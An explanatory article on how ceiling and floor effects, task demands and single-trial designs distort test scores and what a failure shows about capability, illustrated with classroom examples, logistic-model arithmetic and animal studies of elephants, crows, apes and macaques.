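# Ceiling and floor effects in behavioural tests, and what a failed task shows about capability

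## How a test hides differences, and what a failure is evidence for

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for a group that most of its members score at or near the maximum. A floor effect occurs when the test is so hard that most of the group scores at or near the minimum, or no better than guessing. In both cases the scores bunch together and no longer show real differences between the test-takers. Psychologists, teachers, doctors and animal researchers all run into this problem, and more recently so have people who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

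Someone who fails a test may lack the ability it measures, or they may have misread the instructions, been unable to see the materials, or not cared about the reward.

A teacher gives her class of ten-year-olds a written arithmetic test with twenty questions. The test has a ceiling effect if every question is as easy as 3 + 4, because nearly everyone gets 19 or 20 and she cannot pick out a child who can already do long division. It has a floor effect if every question is long division with decimals, because nearly everyone gets 0 or 1 and the scores don't distinguish the children who have mastered subtraction from those who haven't. If she offers four answers to each question, a child who ticks boxes at random will get 5 out of 20 on average. This chance level is the effective floor of a multiple-choice test.

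A child's capability is what she can work out under suitable conditions, while her performance is what she writes down on a particular test. Suppose the test uses word problems in English, and a girl who arrived from Poland last month can do the sums but can't read the questions. Reading English is then a task demand, which is something the test requires for success other than the capability the teacher wants to measure.

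Linguists drew an early version of the distinction between capability and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it, which is subject to limited memory, distractions and slips of the tongue. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" obeys the rules of English, yet most English speakers stumble over it. On Chomsky's view, they stumble because their memory is limited, not because they don't know the grammar. Developmental psychologists later applied the distinction to children, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* extends it to machine-learning systems.

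Anyone can use the distinction between capability and performance to defend a claim about capability, by blaming every failure on performance. To prevent this, researchers need to estimate how often a capable test-taker would fail the particular test.

### Too hard, or hard in the wrong way

A Polish girl who can't read the questions on a maths test gets the same zero as classmates who can't do long division. Easier sums would spread out her classmates' scores but leave hers at zero. She needs the questions translated, which wouldn't help the others.

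Difficulty and motivation can both affect the score on a single test. *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* (Hånell and Marklund, 2014) discusses the rotarod, a rotating drum on which a mouse has to keep its balance. At a constant speed, the drum is either too slow to challenge a healthy mouse or too fast for an injured one. Many laboratories therefore use an accelerating drum, which starts at a speed that only severely impaired animals find demanding and ends at one that challenges healthy mice. This solves the problem of difficulty but not the problem of motivation. A mouse stays on the drum because it is afraid of falling, so a less fearful mouse may come off sooner even if its balance is just as good. Hånell and Marklund conclude that the score on a test of this kind always reflects both ability and motivation, so researchers can compare abilities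 only if motivation is about equal across the animals.

### The logistic model

A simple model shows how much a badly pitched test loses. The one-parameter logistic model gives each test-taker a single number, ability, and each question a single number, difficulty, on the same scale. Only the gap between the two numbers matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One point of extra ability raises it to 73%, two points to 88%, three to 95% and four to 98%. The ceiling effect is this shrinking gain, from 23 percentage points for the first extra point of ability to 3 for the fourth.

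Suppose two people have abilities of 3 and 4, and each answers twenty questions. The table gives their expected scores on three tests.

| Difficulty of all 20 questions | Expected score, ability 3 | Expected score, ability 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.05 | 19.64 | 0.59 |
| 3.5 | 7.55 | 12.45 | 4.90 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The two people's expected scores are about 19.1 and 19.6 correct on the easy test, and about 7.6 and 12.4 on the test of difficulty 3.5. The gap is eight times as wide, although neither person has changed. At difficulty 7 the gap is the same as on the easy test, because the curve has the same shape at the bottom as at the top.

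Because scores also depend on luck, the abler person scores higher on the easy test only about half the time. The two tie in 37% of cases, and the weaker person scores higher in the remaining 13% or so. On the test of difficulty 3.5, the abler person scores higher about 92% of the time.

A question's contribution to a test is usually measured by its information, which in this model is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the person gets it right. Information peaks at 0.25 when P is one half, which happens when difficulty equals ability. For the person of ability 4, a question of difficulty 3.5 has information of 0.235 and a question of difficulty 0 has 0.018, so it would take about thirteen of the easy questions to estimate her ability as precisely as one of the harder ones. With twenty questions, the standard error of her estimated ability is about 0.5 on the harder test and 1.7 on the easy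 one. An error of 1.7 is too large to distinguish an ability of 3 from an ability of 4.

The tester has to know roughly how able people are before she can choose the right questions. One way to handle this is with tiered tests, in which the result of a first test sets the difficulty of the next.

Guessing makes scores near the floor harder to interpret than scores near the ceiling. Suppose the twenty questions have four options each and anyone who doesn't know an answer guesses. At difficulty 7, our two people would expect about 5.3 and 5.7 correct. The gap has shrunk to 0.4, while luck alone moves each score up or down by about 2. Someone who guesses every answer gets 8 or more right in about one attempt in ten, so a pupil who scores 8 and another who scores 4 may both know none of the answers.

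Little of this depends on the particular formula. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, work through the mathematics of scales that have a floor and a ceiling. The logit, log(P/(1 − P)), is the inverse of the logistic curve and one valid way, though not the only one, to stretch such a scale into an unbounded one. A different curve would give slightly different numbers in the table, but any curve that flattens at both ends loses differences at both ends.

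The model leaves out task demands. A crude way to include them is to multiply the expected score by the chance that the test-taker meets the demand. If a pupil of ability 4 understands only half of the questions and scores nothing on the others, her expected score is 6.2 out of 20 at difficulty 3.5 and 9.8 at difficulty 0. It never exceeds 10, however easy the sums get. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is therefore to lower the difficulty. If the score climbs towards the maximum, the questions were too hard, but if it levels off well below the maximum, something else is limiting it.

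### What ceilings and floors do to the statistics

Most research compares groups, but the losses don't average out in a large sample. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people who took the same test twice, with a true gain of half a standard deviation and a hard cap on the scores. When 10% of the first scores were at the cap, the measured gain was about 15% too small. At 20% it was about 28% too small, and at 30% about 39%.

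The last figure can be worked out from the share of people at the cap. With 30% at the cap, the average on the first test is 0.19 standard deviations too low. Everyone then improves by 0.50 standard deviations, which raises the share at the cap to 49% and makes the average on the second test 0.39 too low. The measured gain is therefore only 0.30, because the test underestimates the group's average by more as more people reach the cap.

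A ceiling can also create a difference where none exists. In another set of simulations, Wang and Li gave both tests the same true average but made the second set of scores more spread out. The cap cuts more off a wide distribution than off a narrow one, so the second average looks lower. A standard t-test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. With 30% of first scores at the cap, it gave one 46% of the time with 100 people and 99% of the time with 500, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not the bias from the cap.

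Wang and Li also reanalysed real data from 96 adults aged 19 to 30, who tried to recall a list of 12 words on several occasions. On the last two occasions, 33% and then 42% recalled all 12. The raw averages differed by 0.18 of a word, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). A Tobit model, which treats a score of 12 as "12 or more", estimated the difference at 0.38 of a word, which was significant (p = 0.045).

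The correction assumes that the hidden scores follow a bell curve and that there is something above 12 to measure. Some maximum scores are true limits, the best the person can do, and Wang and Li warn that these call for other methods. Even when both assumptions hold, the model recovers the group's average but not the order of the individuals. Forty people scored 12 on the last occasion, and no analysis of those scores alone can identify which of them had the best memory.

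A ceiling distorts the spread of scores more than the average. If a test caps the top 30% of a bell curve, the average drops by only 0.19 standard deviations, but the variance falls by 44%. A ceiling could therefore easily give a false answer to a researcher studying whether older people differ from one another more than younger people do. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* reports strong signs of a ceiling in the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia, and shows with simulated scores that a cap distorts the median much less than the variance.

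A ceiling also weakens correlations, but only slightly until many people reach it. If two traits correlate at 0.60 and 30% of people reach the maximum score on the test of one trait, the measured correlation is still about 0.56. If 80% reach it, the correlation falls to about 0.39. A weak correlation between two tests may therefore mean that they measure different things or that one was too easy, so the first thing to check is the distribution of scores.

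### Interactions that exist only on the score scale

In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on the level of another, as when a course helps weak pupils more than strong ones. Ceiling and floor effects easily create false interactions.

Suppose a course raises every pupil's ability by 1 point, and two pupils whose abilities start at 0 and 3 answer twenty questions before and after it. If the questions have difficulty 0, the weaker pupil's score rises from 10 to 14.6 and the stronger pupil's from 19.1 to 19.6, so the course seems to help the weaker pupil nearly eight times as much. If the questions have difficulty 3.5, the weaker pupil's score rises from 0.6 to 1.5 and the stronger pupil's from 7.6 to 12.4, so the course seems to help the stronger pupil more. Two researchers using different questions could therefore report their data correctly and still reach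 opposite conclusions about which pupil the course helps more.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that in general a proportion of correct answers matters only as a measure of something underlying it, such as the strength of a memory. Until the researcher specifies how the two are related, an interaction in the proportions may mean nothing. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) returned to this point in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. If the two lines on the graph do not cross, some rescaling of the scores will remove the interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a rescaling that keeps scores in order cannot remove a crossing, because a crossing depends on which score is higher.

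Scores can mislead in this way even when nobody is close to the top or bottom. Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert (2014), in *Measuring forgetting*, describe two groups who learn some material and then forget part of it. The first group drops from 80 correct answers to 50 and the second from 70 to 40, so both lose 30. The second group lost a larger share of what it had learned, 43% against 37.5%. But the first group did worse when measured by the increase in errors, which was 150% (from 20 to 50) against 100% for the second group (from 30 to 60).

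Elliott and colleagues advise bringing both groups to the same level before the forgetting starts. But if everyone practises until they are perfect, some people will have gone well past what a perfect score requires, and their first losses won't show. They therefore suggest a target below 100%, and mention a study that used 80% on a word list and matched its groups without a ceiling effect.

### How common is it?

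Floor and ceiling effects are very common, judging by EMOTICOM, a set of computer tasks that test hot cognition, the processing of emotional information, such as recognising a frightened face or learning from rewards. Dam, Thystrup and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the EMOTICOM Test Battery*, gave 11 of the tasks to 100 healthy Danes. They counted a floor or ceiling effect when at least 10% of people got the lowest or highest possible score. Of the 42 main outcomes, 16 met that threshold, and in 8 of them between 30% and 55% of people scored at one extreme. The cut-off is a convention. According to *The genetic technologies questionnaire in the Greek-speaking population*, some researchers set no fixed threshold and others use one as high as 20%.

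In one EMOTICOM task, people see a face and respond only if it has a certain expression. When they had to pick out happy faces among neutral ones, 47% got a perfect score. In another task, people try to learn which of two coloured circles usually pays out. Dam and colleagues could not calculate a learning rate for 32 of the 100 participants, because the formula assumes that the person does better than chance. Many participants said afterwards that they had found no pattern and had kept guessing. They were healthy adults with an average IQ of 110, so a patient group would presumably have done no better.

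The headline figure needs a small correction, most of which Dam and colleagues supply themselves. Four of the eight severe cases come from two tasks that measure people's strategies. In one of them, a Prisoner's Dilemma, players choose whether to share money or steal it, and over half of the participants never stole from a cooperative opponent. Those participants were being nice or careful, and had not hit the floor of any ability.

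The battery also shows how hard it is to prove that a ceiling made a test's scores less repeatable. Forty-nine people took the tests again a few weeks later. On the face task, the scores for happy faces among sad ones had a 38% ceiling, and the agreement between first and second scores was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Dam and colleagues attribute the task's poor agreement partly to its ceilings. But the happy-among-neutral scores had an even bigger ceiling, 47%, and their agreement was 0.62, so ceilings alone don't seem to explain the poor agreement.

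Researchers can just as easily blame a ceiling too quickly. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Simone Schnall, in which people who had read words about cleanliness judged moral wrongs less harshly. A replication found no such effect. Schnall replied that its participants had given so many maximum ratings that no difference could have shown. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways, and most of them disagreed with her. One simulated the replication, including its ceiling, and found that a t-test would still have detected an effect of the original size 70% to 84% of the time. The right way to assess a claim like Schnall's is to work out how often the test would have detected the effect if it were real.

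### Failure as evidence

The same reasoning works for a single test-taker, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

P(capable | fails) = P(fails | capable) × P(capable) / P(fails)

Suppose that 100 of 200 test-takers have a capability, so each has a 50% chance of having it before the test, and that those without it always fail. If capable test-takers fail 60% of the time, 160 people fail in all and 60 of them are capable. Someone who failed then still has a 37.5% chance (60/160) of having the capability, so the failure is weak evidence that they lack it. If capable test-takers fail only 5% of the time, 105 people fail and 5 of them are capable. The chance drops to just under 5%, so the failure is strong evidence.

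In the logistic model above, a person of ability 3 fails a question of difficulty 3.5 about 62% of the time and a question of difficulty 0 about 5% of the time. The easy question is nearly useless for separating two able people, but failing it is better evidence that somebody lacks the ability. A tester who wants to rank people should therefore pick questions that they get right about half the time, but concluding that a capability is absent requires a question that capable people almost never get wrong.

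The starting probability also matters. Someone who was 90% sure of the capability beforehand should still be 84% sure after a failure on the 60% test, and 31% sure after a failure on the 5% test. So two people with different starting probabilities can both reason correctly about the same failure and still disagree. Repeated, independent failures on the 5% test will make them disagree much less.

Guessing makes a failure even weaker evidence that someone lacks the capability. If people without it pass a quarter of the time by luck, only 75 of the 100 fail. The chance that someone who fails has the capability then rises from 37.5% to 44% on the test that 60% of capable people fail, and from just under 5% to just over 6% on the test that 5% of them fail. A pass also stops being proof of the capability. On the first test, 40 capable people and 25 lucky guessers pass, so someone who passes is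 only 62% likely to have it.

Running the test again usually adds less evidence than independent attempts would, because capable test-takers tend to fail for the same reasons each time. The girl who could not read English, for example, still won't be able to read it the next day. Suppose capable people fail 60% of the time. If each attempt were independent of the last, five failures in a row would lower the probability of the capability from 50% to about 7%. When the failures share a cause, the probability falls less.

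Suppose 50 of the 100 capable test-takers cannot follow the instructions and fail every time, while the other 50 understand them and fail one attempt in five. On the first attempt, 60 of the 100 fail, as before. After five attempts, nearly everyone who has failed every time is either one of the 50 who cannot follow the instructions or one of the 100 who lack the capability. The probability that someone with five failures has the capability is therefore about one third, and it is still one third after a hundred attempts. More failures in the same format only rule out bad luck, which caused just 10 of the 60 first-attempt failures among capable test-takers.

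A positive control deals with the main problem directly. It is a task with the same materials, format and reward that a willing test-taker should be able to pass even without the capability being tested. For the arithmetic test, it could be a word problem in the same English that asks the child to copy out the larger of two numbers. Suppose half of the people without the capability also cannot follow the instructions, and everyone who can follow them passes the control. Among those who pass it, a single failure on the real test now lowers the probability of the capability to 17%, and three failures lower it to below 1%. Among those who fail the control, the probability stays at 50% however often they fail the real test, so counting those failures gives no information about the capability.

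In the Morris water maze, a rat has to remember where a platform lies hidden under cloudy water. A rat that never finds it may have a poor memory, or it may see poorly, swim weakly or be content to float. Laboratories therefore often add trials with a visible platform, which a rat with no memory of the place can still reach if it can see and swim and wants to get out. In their checklist for choosing a test, Hånell and Marklund ask which sense the animal relies on and whether the experimenter can confirm that it works. They describe a device for checking eyesight that surrounds the animal with screens of moving stripes. An animal that can see the stripes turns its head by reflex, so the check needs no reward or cooperation.

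Passing a control task rules out an explanation for failure only if the control makes the same demand as the real test. A rat that swims to a visible platform is not blind, but it may still fail to find a hidden one because it panics after a minute of fruitless swimming. The control doesn't test for this, because a rat that can see the platform gets out of the water much sooner. Similarly, a child who can copy out the larger number can read a short question, but she may still be unable to hold a long one in mind.

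## Elephants and other animals in tests of problem solving and self-control

Elephants have large brains and use tools more often, and in more ways, than any other non-primate mammal. But until 2011, they had done poorly in tests of problem solving. The standard for comparison came from Wolfgang Köhler's classic experiments, in which chimpanzees used boxes and sticks to get bananas that hung out of reach. The chimpanzees seemed to find the solution suddenly, without trial and error.

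In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) first gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington bamboo sticks and put fruit out of reach on the far side of the bars. The elephants used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors, but none used a stick to reach for the fruit.

The researchers then moved outdoors. They hung a bamboo branch with fruit on it from a cable, too high for the elephants to reach with their trunks, and left sticks in the yard along with something to stand on. The two adult females, Ambika (61) and Shanthi (33), had an aluminium tub that they already knew how to stand on for examinations. Shanthi's seven-year-old son, Kandula, had a plastic cube about 60 cm high that he was used to playing with. The objects differed because the cube might not have held the adults and Kandula might have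 thrown the tub.

In 28 sessions the females reached up for the food but never used a stick to try to get it or moved the tub. Kandula also failed in his first six sessions, moving the cube in two of them but never towards the food. In the seventh he got the fruit off a low branch but couldn't pull the branch down. He walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on the cube and took the branch with his trunk. The next day he did it again within about two minutes of seeing a branch he couldn't reach. He used the cube nine times in that session, once to reach blossoms on a tree at the edge of the yard.

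Follow-up tests made it unlikely that the elephant had succeeded by accident. The researchers put the cube up to 21 metres from the food, then behind a fence, then twice in a walled passage that he couldn't see into when he entered the yard. He fetched it every time, and on the second visit to the passage he went straight there. When they swapped the cube for a tractor tyre, he stood on the tyre in three sessions out of four. Finally, they gave him three wooden blocks and hung the food so high that he would have to stack all three to reach it using the blocks. He rolled a large ball under the food instead and balanced on that. In three sessions he also stacked two of the blocks, which left his trunk several inches short.

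### Why the sticks may have failed

Foerder and colleagues think that earlier studies went wrong by treating the trunk as a hand. An elephant also uses the tip of its trunk to find food by smell and touch. When it holds a stick, the tip curls backwards and may close, so the elephant loses both senses while it is trying to locate the fruit. It is roughly as if a person had to shut her eyes to hold a rake. This hardly matters for scratching, which is what elephants mostly use tools for. Foerder and colleagues cite an extensive review of elephant tool use that found only one example of an elephant using a tool held in its trunk to get food.

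The explanation accounts for the failure with sticks better than for the females' failure to use the tub, because a tub leaves the trunk free. The females ignored the tub for 28 sessions. Shanthi had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her adolescence, so her failure can't mean that she had never been capable of it. She may have lost interest or forgotten, or the tub may have been more awkward to move than the cube Kandula used. Because the platforms differed, the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

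It also doesn't test the trunk explanation directly. A direct test would need a stick problem in which the elephant doesn't have to smell or feel for the food, such as pressing a lever with the stick to make fruit drop somewhere else. If elephants solved this problem but still didn't rake in fruit, the loss of smell and touch would be a much more convincing explanation.

It is unclear whether Kandula had an insight. The usual definition requires a new and useful response that appears suddenly and without trial and error. His first use of the cube fits, but he had played with the cube before, had learned to stand on a tub, and had spent six sessions looking at food he couldn't reach. Foerder and colleagues mention a model of learning in which an animal gathers evidence without showing it, then switches strategy abruptly once it has enough. To an observer, that would look the same as insight.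 They also concede that the stacking may not have been insight, since he kept going back to single blocks.

One success is enough to show that an elephant can fetch an object and stand on it to reach food, however the dispute over insight is resolved. It is weak evidence of how many elephants could do the same, because one success in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If the researchers had stopped after the sixth session, all three elephants would have failed.

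### Two tests of inhibitory control

Claims about whole species usually rest on simpler tests that many animals can take. Many of these tests, including the two most relevant here, concern inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse or a habit to reach a goal.

In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides food under cup A and lets the animal find it several times, so the animal gets used to looking there. Then she moves the food to cup B while the animal watches. An animal that still goes to A has made the A-not-B error.

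In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food out of the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food through the wall but still has to go round to the end to get it. Bumping into the front of the tube counts as an error.

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, compared 567 animals from 36 species on these two tasks. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of a species' score. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praises the size of the database but denies that it gives any insight into the evolution of self-control. Many researchers reserve that term for choices between rewards, such as turning down a small one now for a large one later.

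Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers, including this one. Great apes came close to the maximum on both tasks, whereas all five Asian elephants that MacLean and colleagues had tested on A-not-B failed. Elephants have far larger brains than apes, so they stood out as an exception to the rule that species with larger brains do better.

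### Five choices

That exception, a score of zero, rested on only five choices, one by each elephant. MacLean and colleagues gave each animal ten trials on the cylinder task but only one on A-not-B, as Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) point out in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. If every elephant had a 45% chance of choosing correctly, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. The result does show that elephants did worse than apes on this task, because animals that pass 90% of the time would almost never produce five failures in a row, but it doesn't show that the elephants' true success rate is near zero.

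A single trial also hides differences within a species. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* describes five rooks that took the same kind of test repeatedly. Two never made the A-not-B error. Two made it on their first trial and then chose correctly six times in a row. The fifth, Connelly, made it seven times before he stopped. With one trial each, three of the five would have failed, and the two that learned after one mistake would have looked the same as Connelly. The drawback of repeated trials is that a bird may learn how to choose correctly from finding an empty cup. Researchers can report the first trial separately from the rest to show both how the birds chose before they could learn from the test and how they differed over repeated trials.

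Kabadayi and colleagues also criticise the use of three cups, of which the middle one never held food. An animal that searched there had formed no habit of doing so, but apparently received the same fail as one that returned to A.

But even a return to A is ambiguous. An elephant that hadn't noticed the experimenter move the food would also go to A, and sensibly, because the food had always been there. The trials before the switch don't rule this out, because an animal can keep finding food at A by remembering the place, without watching the experimenter's hands.

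Elephants rely less on sight than on smell, hearing and touch. Asian elephants don't follow human pointing, according to studies cited in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (Hope, Jacobson and colleagues, 2026). Following a pointing arm is different from tracking a hand that carries food, but both require attention to a person's arm. Hope and colleagues therefore doubt that the A-not-B test was suitable for elephants.

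### Crows that learned to watch a hand

The best test of this suspicion used New Caledonian crows. In *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016) gave the crows the A-not-B task before and after training. Some birds learned to track a reward that a person moved by hand, while the others practised an unrelated choice task that also required inhibitory control. The birds trained in hand-tracking were more likely to pass A-not-B afterwards. According to the review by Loyant and colleagues, these crows performed about as well as non-human primates.

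The comparison group makes this result informative. If the crows had failed for lack of inhibitory control, practice at holding back should have helped at least as much as practice at watching hands. Any training would also have made the birds calmer around people and more used to being tested, and both groups got that benefit. So for crows, following the hand was a task demand that caused a large part of the original failure.

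Elephants may have failed for the same reason. The crow result makes this more likely, because it shows that the test can produce this kind of failure in an intelligent animal, but confirming it would require giving elephants comparable training. Researchers have since taken the same precaution with other birds. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) represent object trajectory and identity* describes how ten kea (New Zealand parrots) went through three stages of training in tracking human hands before the experiment began.

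Performance on the cylinder task also depends on factors other than self-control. An animal that has never encountered glass or clear plastic may not understand why it can't reach the food directly. Pheasants do better on such tests if they have had experience with transparent surfaces. A hungrier animal may find it harder to hold back, and the visibility of the reward also affects performance. A low score can therefore mean that an animal is impulsive, or only that it is hungry or unfamiliar with transparent materials.

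*Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the question of whether the cylinder task is a poor measure of motor self-regulation. Parrots are a good test case because they will forgo an immediate reward and wait longer for a better one than most animals that researchers have tested, which suggests that they have some control over their impulses.

### Apes at the top of one test and near the bottom of another

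Great apes' scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. They score near the ceiling on the A-not-B and cylinder tasks. In the swing door task, food sits behind one of two doors, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other door and take the food from behind. The apes averaged 24% on this task, and none of the three monkey species tested succeeded.

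Neither kind of test is very useful for comparing the best performers. Kabadayi and colleagues rated ravens equal to great apes because the ravens scored 100% on the cylinder task. The two may well be equal, but species that reach the ceiling get the same score even if their abilities differ. The result is stronger as evidence against the rule about brain size, because ravens have much smaller brains than apes and a ceiling can't give a poor performer a high score.

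Loyant and colleagues found few clear floor or ceiling effects in the four tasks they could compare most widely, and suggest that researchers use pilot studies to adjust each task to the species. This is sensible within a species, but it makes comparisons between species harder to interpret because the adjustment can remove the difference that researchers are trying to measure.

A test set at the wrong difficulty can also hide a relationship between two traits. *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* reports on free-ranging Japanese macaques. On A-not-B, 86 monkeys averaged 37% correct, where guessing would give 33%. On the cylinder, 119 averaged 54%. Monkeys more central in the grooming network did better on the cylinder, but centrality made no difference on A-not-B. Social position may be unrelated to whatever A-not-B measures, but a test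 on which the group as a whole does no better than chance is poorly suited to detecting a relationship.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

MacLean and colleagues found a strong correlation across species between scores on the A-not-B and cylinder tasks. The correlation mostly disappears among individuals of the same species, and a later analysis of individual scores from the same project found none.

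Scores on two tests can correlate across species even if they don't correlate among apes. Suppose that every ape passes both tests and every duck fails both. The correlation across species is then perfect, but no correlation can be calculated among the apes because they all have the same score. The correlation across species depends on group averages, while the correlation among apes depends on differences between individuals. Ceilings, floors and one-trial scores all weaken correlations within a group, as the simple model of test scores would predict.

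Pheasants that do well on the cylinder test don't reliably do well at walking round a barrier, even though both tests require the animal to turn away from the direct route. Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and Range (2015), in *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control*, found the same lack of agreement between the cylinder test and a detour test in dogs and wolves, and said it isn't clear whether the two tests measure the same process.

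*Validation of a battery of inhibitory control tasks reveals a multifaceted structure* reports a more careful attempt with monkeys. The researchers first checked that each of their three tests produced the errors expected from an impulse, and that the monkeys' scores were consistent when they were retested. Scores were correlated between two of the tests, in which the monkeys had to ignore a distracting picture or withhold a movement. Scores on the third test, in which they had to drop a rule they had learned earlier, were not correlated with either. Because the scores were consistent, unreliability is a less likely explanation for the lack of correlation than in most of this research, and the monkeys probably did use different abilities.

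In the papers that Loyant and colleagues reviewed, dogs averaged 73% on the cylinder task. That leaves some room for higher scores, but the task can't show differences between dogs that make no errors. A harder test could keep the barrier and increase the temptation, for example with a more visible reward, which weakens animals' ability to hold back. It could also change the barrier, for example to a V-shaped fence that the dog has to walk around.

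Using a more tempting reward in the cylinder task leaves most of the task unchanged, so there is a fair chance that it still measures the same thing, though scores may also reflect how much each dog likes the food. Replacing the cylinder with a fence is a bigger change. The dog must move its whole body away from the food, and it may fail because it doesn't see the way round. A study of 552 dogs found that the cylinder and two detour tests had something in common, but several smaller studies of dogs found no correlation between such tests. A researcher who swaps the cylinder for a fence and gets a wider spread of scores therefore can't assume that she has recovered the differences that the cylinder hid, because the fence may have revealed other ones.

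To find out, she could give both versions to the same dogs and look only at those that made a few errors on the easy one. These dogs should rank in roughly the same order on the hard one. If they don't, the new test is measuring something else, or the scores on one of the two tests are mostly noise.

### A box for elephants

Hope and colleagues were the first to give elephants a detour test. In a study published in September 2026, they tested 16 Asian elephants aged 4 to 60 at the National Elephant Institute in Lampang, Thailand. They mounted a box, 40 cm across with one open side, on a tree at the elephant's eye level and fixed a piece of fruit to the inside of the back panel.

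An elephant first had four trials with an opaque box, in which it learned to reach over the top or under the bottom to the open side. It then had four trials with a transparent box that opened the same way. This box had five small holes in the front so that the elephant could smell the fruit straight ahead as well as see it. A second session repeated the procedure with the opening on the opposite side. The main measure was the time between the elephant first touching the box and the tip of its trunk entering the opening.

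The elephants took 1.5 seconds on average in the last trial with the opaque box and 1.2 seconds in the first trial with the transparent one, a difference well within the range of chance. If the fruit had tempted them to push at the front, they should have taken longer when the box became transparent.

This could reflect excellent self-control, or the transparent box may never have tempted the elephants. Hope and colleagues think they were more likely repeating a movement they had learned. In a good test of inhibitory control, animals should first give in to the impulse and then improve, but these elephants showed no sign of that pattern. They did notice that the box had changed, since they kept their trunks inside it for 8.5 seconds instead of 5.9, but this doesn't show that they wanted to reach through the transparent wall.

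An easy task can let an animal pass without the capability being tested, much as an unrelated task demand can make a capable animal fail. A pass is good evidence of a capability only if an animal without it would probably fail. Suppose an elephant has a 50% chance of having good self-control, elephants with good self-control always pass, and impulsive elephants pass 90% of the time because the box doesn't tempt them. A pass then raises the probability that the elephant has good self-control from 50% to only 53%.

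### Turning the box

Hope and colleagues had already prepared a harder test. In the third session they used only the transparent box and turned it after every four trials, so that the opening was on the left, then the right, then the top or bottom. After each turn, the movement that had worked in the previous four trials no longer worked. In the fourth session the opening changed position on every trial.

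The turning slowed the elephants from an average of 2.2 seconds in the last trial before a change to 8.2 seconds in the first trial after it. They sped up again over the next trials with the same opening. All of them found the opening in under a minute in every trial that counted. When the opening changed every trial, they averaged 4.5 seconds and got neither faster nor slower over the eight trials.

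Hope and colleagues attribute the delay to a habit that the elephants had to overcome, and quickly did. That is plausible, but part of the delay probably has a simpler cause. The elephants didn't seem to know where the opening was until they had touched the box. They reached in without first touching the outside in only 8 of 208 trials in which the opening had just moved, compared with 70 of 416 in which it hadn't. An animal with no habit would also need time to find an opening in a new place, so the time taken to get in reflects both searching and resisting the habit. Counting how often the trunk went first to the side where the opening used to be would separate the two better.

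The harder test also showed an effect of age. Older elephants took longer to find the opening after the box was turned, whereas age had no detectable effect on how long the elephants took with the first transparent boxes. Nearly all of them got into those boxes within a second or two, which left little room for a measurable age difference. Sex made no difference in either version, but only four of the males were ten or older, and males leave their mothers' herd at about 10 to 15.

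Elephants have a reputation for staying mentally sharp in old age, and older matriarchs seem to hold much of a herd's knowledge, so a mental decline would be surprising. Hope and colleagues tried to distinguish such a decline from slower trunk movement by adjusting for how long each elephant took in the trial just before the change. But the elephant already knew where to reach in that trial, so the adjustment accounts for slow reaching but not slow searching. An old elephant with a less sensitive trunk tip could look impulsive on this measure when it is only taking longer to feel its way round the box.

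The sample was also small and mostly young, and it excluded a 64-year-old female. She didn't complete the task and showed no interest in it, so the researchers stopped working with her. Counting her as the slowest elephant would have strengthened the trend with age, but nobody could have said whether she was incapable or just bored.

The entry times are much better for describing the group than for ranking individuals. Stable differences between elephants accounted for about 26% of the variation in the first two sessions, 8% in the third and none in the fourth. A few trials with the box would therefore be little help in judging which of two elephants had more self-control.

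### What would count as a real species difference

Species can still differ in ability. A chimpanzee and a pigeon, for example, probably don't have the same inhibitory control, and a researcher who attributes every failure to task demands will never discover the difference. The results for elephants are also consistent with each other. Elephants failed a test that involved watching a person move food and passed one that involved reaching round a box, and the first test may require an ability that the second doesn't.

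Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, argue that simple motor inhibition, which they expect to find in most animals, differs from the ability to give up something now for a better outcome later, which they link to life in stable social groups. They analysed five tests that earlier researchers had given to the same primate species. A-not-B clustered with waiting for a better reward. The other three tests, which involved a swing door, reaching around a plexiglass screen, and ignoring the middle of three cups, formed a separate cluster. In their reanalysis of the 36-species data, only monkeys and apes did better than chance on A-not-B.

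That last result could mean that only monkeys and apes have the ability, or merely that they are better at following a human hand, since they use hands themselves. The crows' improvement after training favours the second explanation, at least for crows. The clustering of the tests is harder to dismiss, because all the animals in that analysis were primates.

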